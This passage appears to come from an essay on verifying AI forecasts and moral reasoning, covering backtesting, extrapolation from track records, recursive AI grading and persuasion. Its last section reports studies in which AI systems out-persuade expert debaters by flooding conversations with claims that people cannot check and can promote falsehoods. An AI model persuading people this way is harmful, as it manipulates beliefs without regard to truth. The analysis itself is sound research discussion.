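Researchers could avoid the wait by training capable models only on old data and testing them on long-range forecasts whose outcomes are already known, as Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests. A model that had read nothing written after 2010 could forecast the world of 2024, and researchers could score it the same day. People can't forget what happened after 2010, so comparing the model with experts would require forecasts that experts wrote down at the time. The test would also cover only one stretch of history, in which a single event such as a pandemic could determine the answers to many questions.

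### Extrapolating long-range forecasts

Without such tests, the remaining option is to assume that a system that does well on questions people can check will also do well on those they can't. The best AI systems are about level with top human forecasters on events a few months away. This is evidence about how well they forecast events decades away only to the extent that the two kinds of question require the same skills. Looking up base rates and avoiding overconfidence help with both. But a short-range forecaster can often assume that things will stay roughly as they are, which is a much worse assumption over 20 years.

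Alexander ran into this problem when he asked the same two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. Alexander belongs to a movement that is putting much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He discounted both forecasts because he thinks forecasters have proved themselves on questions like who will win the next election, but much less on long-term or very unusual events. He adds that specialists in AI have predicted its course better than superforecasters have.

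His first reason is sound, but it justifies less confidence in the forecasts rather than a higher probability. Outside the range where people have tested a system, its credences could as easily be too high as too low. His second reason does support a higher probability, since forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. But a treaty depends at least as much on diplomacy as on technology, and knowing how AI will progress may not help much in predicting what two rival governments will sign.

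Alexander finds it awkward that he rejected the systems the first time they seriously challenged his views. People could guard against this by deciding, before they see a system's answers, which questions fall within its tested range. Anyone who would have quoted a 40% forecast in a funding appeal has no good reason to dismiss a 1% forecast as out of range.

### Extrapolating to moral and philosophical questions

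Waiting doesn't reveal whether a philosophical answer is right, so people have to rely more on extrapolating from an AI system's record in other fields. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog for the research organization Forethought, describes a proposal by Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. For example, some might give more weight to intuitions and others to simplicity. People would then trust the philosophical answers of whichever system did best in mathematics, science and forecasting. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

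The argument for the plan is that good reasoning is largely the same across subjects. Evolution didn't select people for getting philosophy right, yet the general intelligence they evolved seems to have led to some philosophical knowledge. People also know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they move beyond the observable universe.

However, in a comment published by Forethought, a reader points out that confidence about the stars comes from well-tested physics, which implies that the edge of the observable universe is nothing special. Extrapolation is strongest when the theory covering the uncheckable question has passed many tests on checkable ones. No comparably tested theory covers both the orbits of planets and moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise.

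Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges the central objection that good reasoning may differ between questions whose answers can be checked and questions whose answers cannot. In science, it may mostly involve finding simple theories that fit the data, while in ethics it may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Suppose two systems have identical records in physics and forecasting and differ only in how they treat moral intuitions. If one concludes that people have strong duties to future generations and the other concludes that they have none, the systems' records cannot show which is right.

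The essay replies that if excellent reasoning in every checkable field isn't enough to assure people that a system's philosophy is right, it is hard to see what would be. Another reader answers that people needn't rely on track records alone. They can also ask whether the system's principles of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and adjust for known differences between the fields. This seems correct, but it makes human judgment part of the test again, and people would consult a superior system to get beyond the limits of that judgment.

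Someone in the same discussion suggests also testing the systems on philosophical questions whose answers people are already confident about. This would catch a system that judged torture for fun acceptable. But it would also make expert opinion the standard for correct answers again. For example, a panel of respected thinkers from an age that accepted slavery would have marked down a system for condemning it.

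Developers could at least test whether reasoning skill carries over between checkable fields. For example, they could pick the system with the best record in physics and forecasting, then see whether it is also the best at medicine. If a different system were best in each field, there would be little reason to trust any of them in ethics. If one system were best in every field tested, the case for trusting it in ethics would be stronger, though nobody would have tested whether its skill carries over to ethics.

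The essay also proposes that philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, and that the best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if judges can recognize when philosophy is better than their own, as people can admire a philosopher they could never equal. One reader doubts that they can in general. Even if they can, mistakes can build up. If each generation had a 90% chance of choosing a better successor, ten generations in a row would do so only 35% of the time. And without proofs or outcomes, a judge may have little to go on except how convincing the arguments are.

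### Why being persuaded is not a test

A convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if true conclusions are easier to argue for than false ones. Suppose a person starts with a credence of 0.5, and a human advocate's arguments persuade her of 60% of true conclusions and 30% of false ones. When she finds herself persuaded, her credence should rise to 0.67. If a more persuasive AI system persuades her of 95% of true conclusions and 90% of false ones, being persuaded should raise her credence only to 0.51, even though she will feel surer than she did after hearing the human advocate.

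AI systems are already more persuasive than experts, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy proposals with either an AI system or a human persuader, and measured their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for about eight hours, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Five to ten months later, most of the effect had faded, but a small part of the AI systems' advantage remained.

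The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a system to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Across the groups in the experiment, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's judgments of whether their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

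These results are good evidence that people notice false claims poorly in a fast conversation, and *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) likewise concludes that language models can promote both truth and falsehood. But these results don't prove that a false claim persuades as well as a true one, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy at random. They also don't show that the AI systems argued for wrong conclusions, since most of the proposals have no agreed right answer.

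*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, argues that super-persuasive AI would damage more than the beliefs it directly changes. If persuasive AI-written arguments for false conclusions are common, anyone convinced by an argument has a reason to doubt that it was convincing because it is true. Philosophers call this reason an undercutting defeater because it removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. The paper's argument assumes that AI will become far more persuasive than people without becoming reliably truthful. If AI were reliably truthful, being persuaded by it would be good evidence for the conclusion.

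Forethought suggests comparing how well a system persuades people of true claims with how well it persuades them of any claim. It cites an earlier test in which models were significantly better at persuading people of true claims. That result is more encouraging than Hackenburg and colleagues' results, and the models, the topics or how much time people had to think may explain the difference. Researchers can make this comparison only on questions with known answers, so using it to decide whether to trust a system's moral arguments would be another extrapolation.
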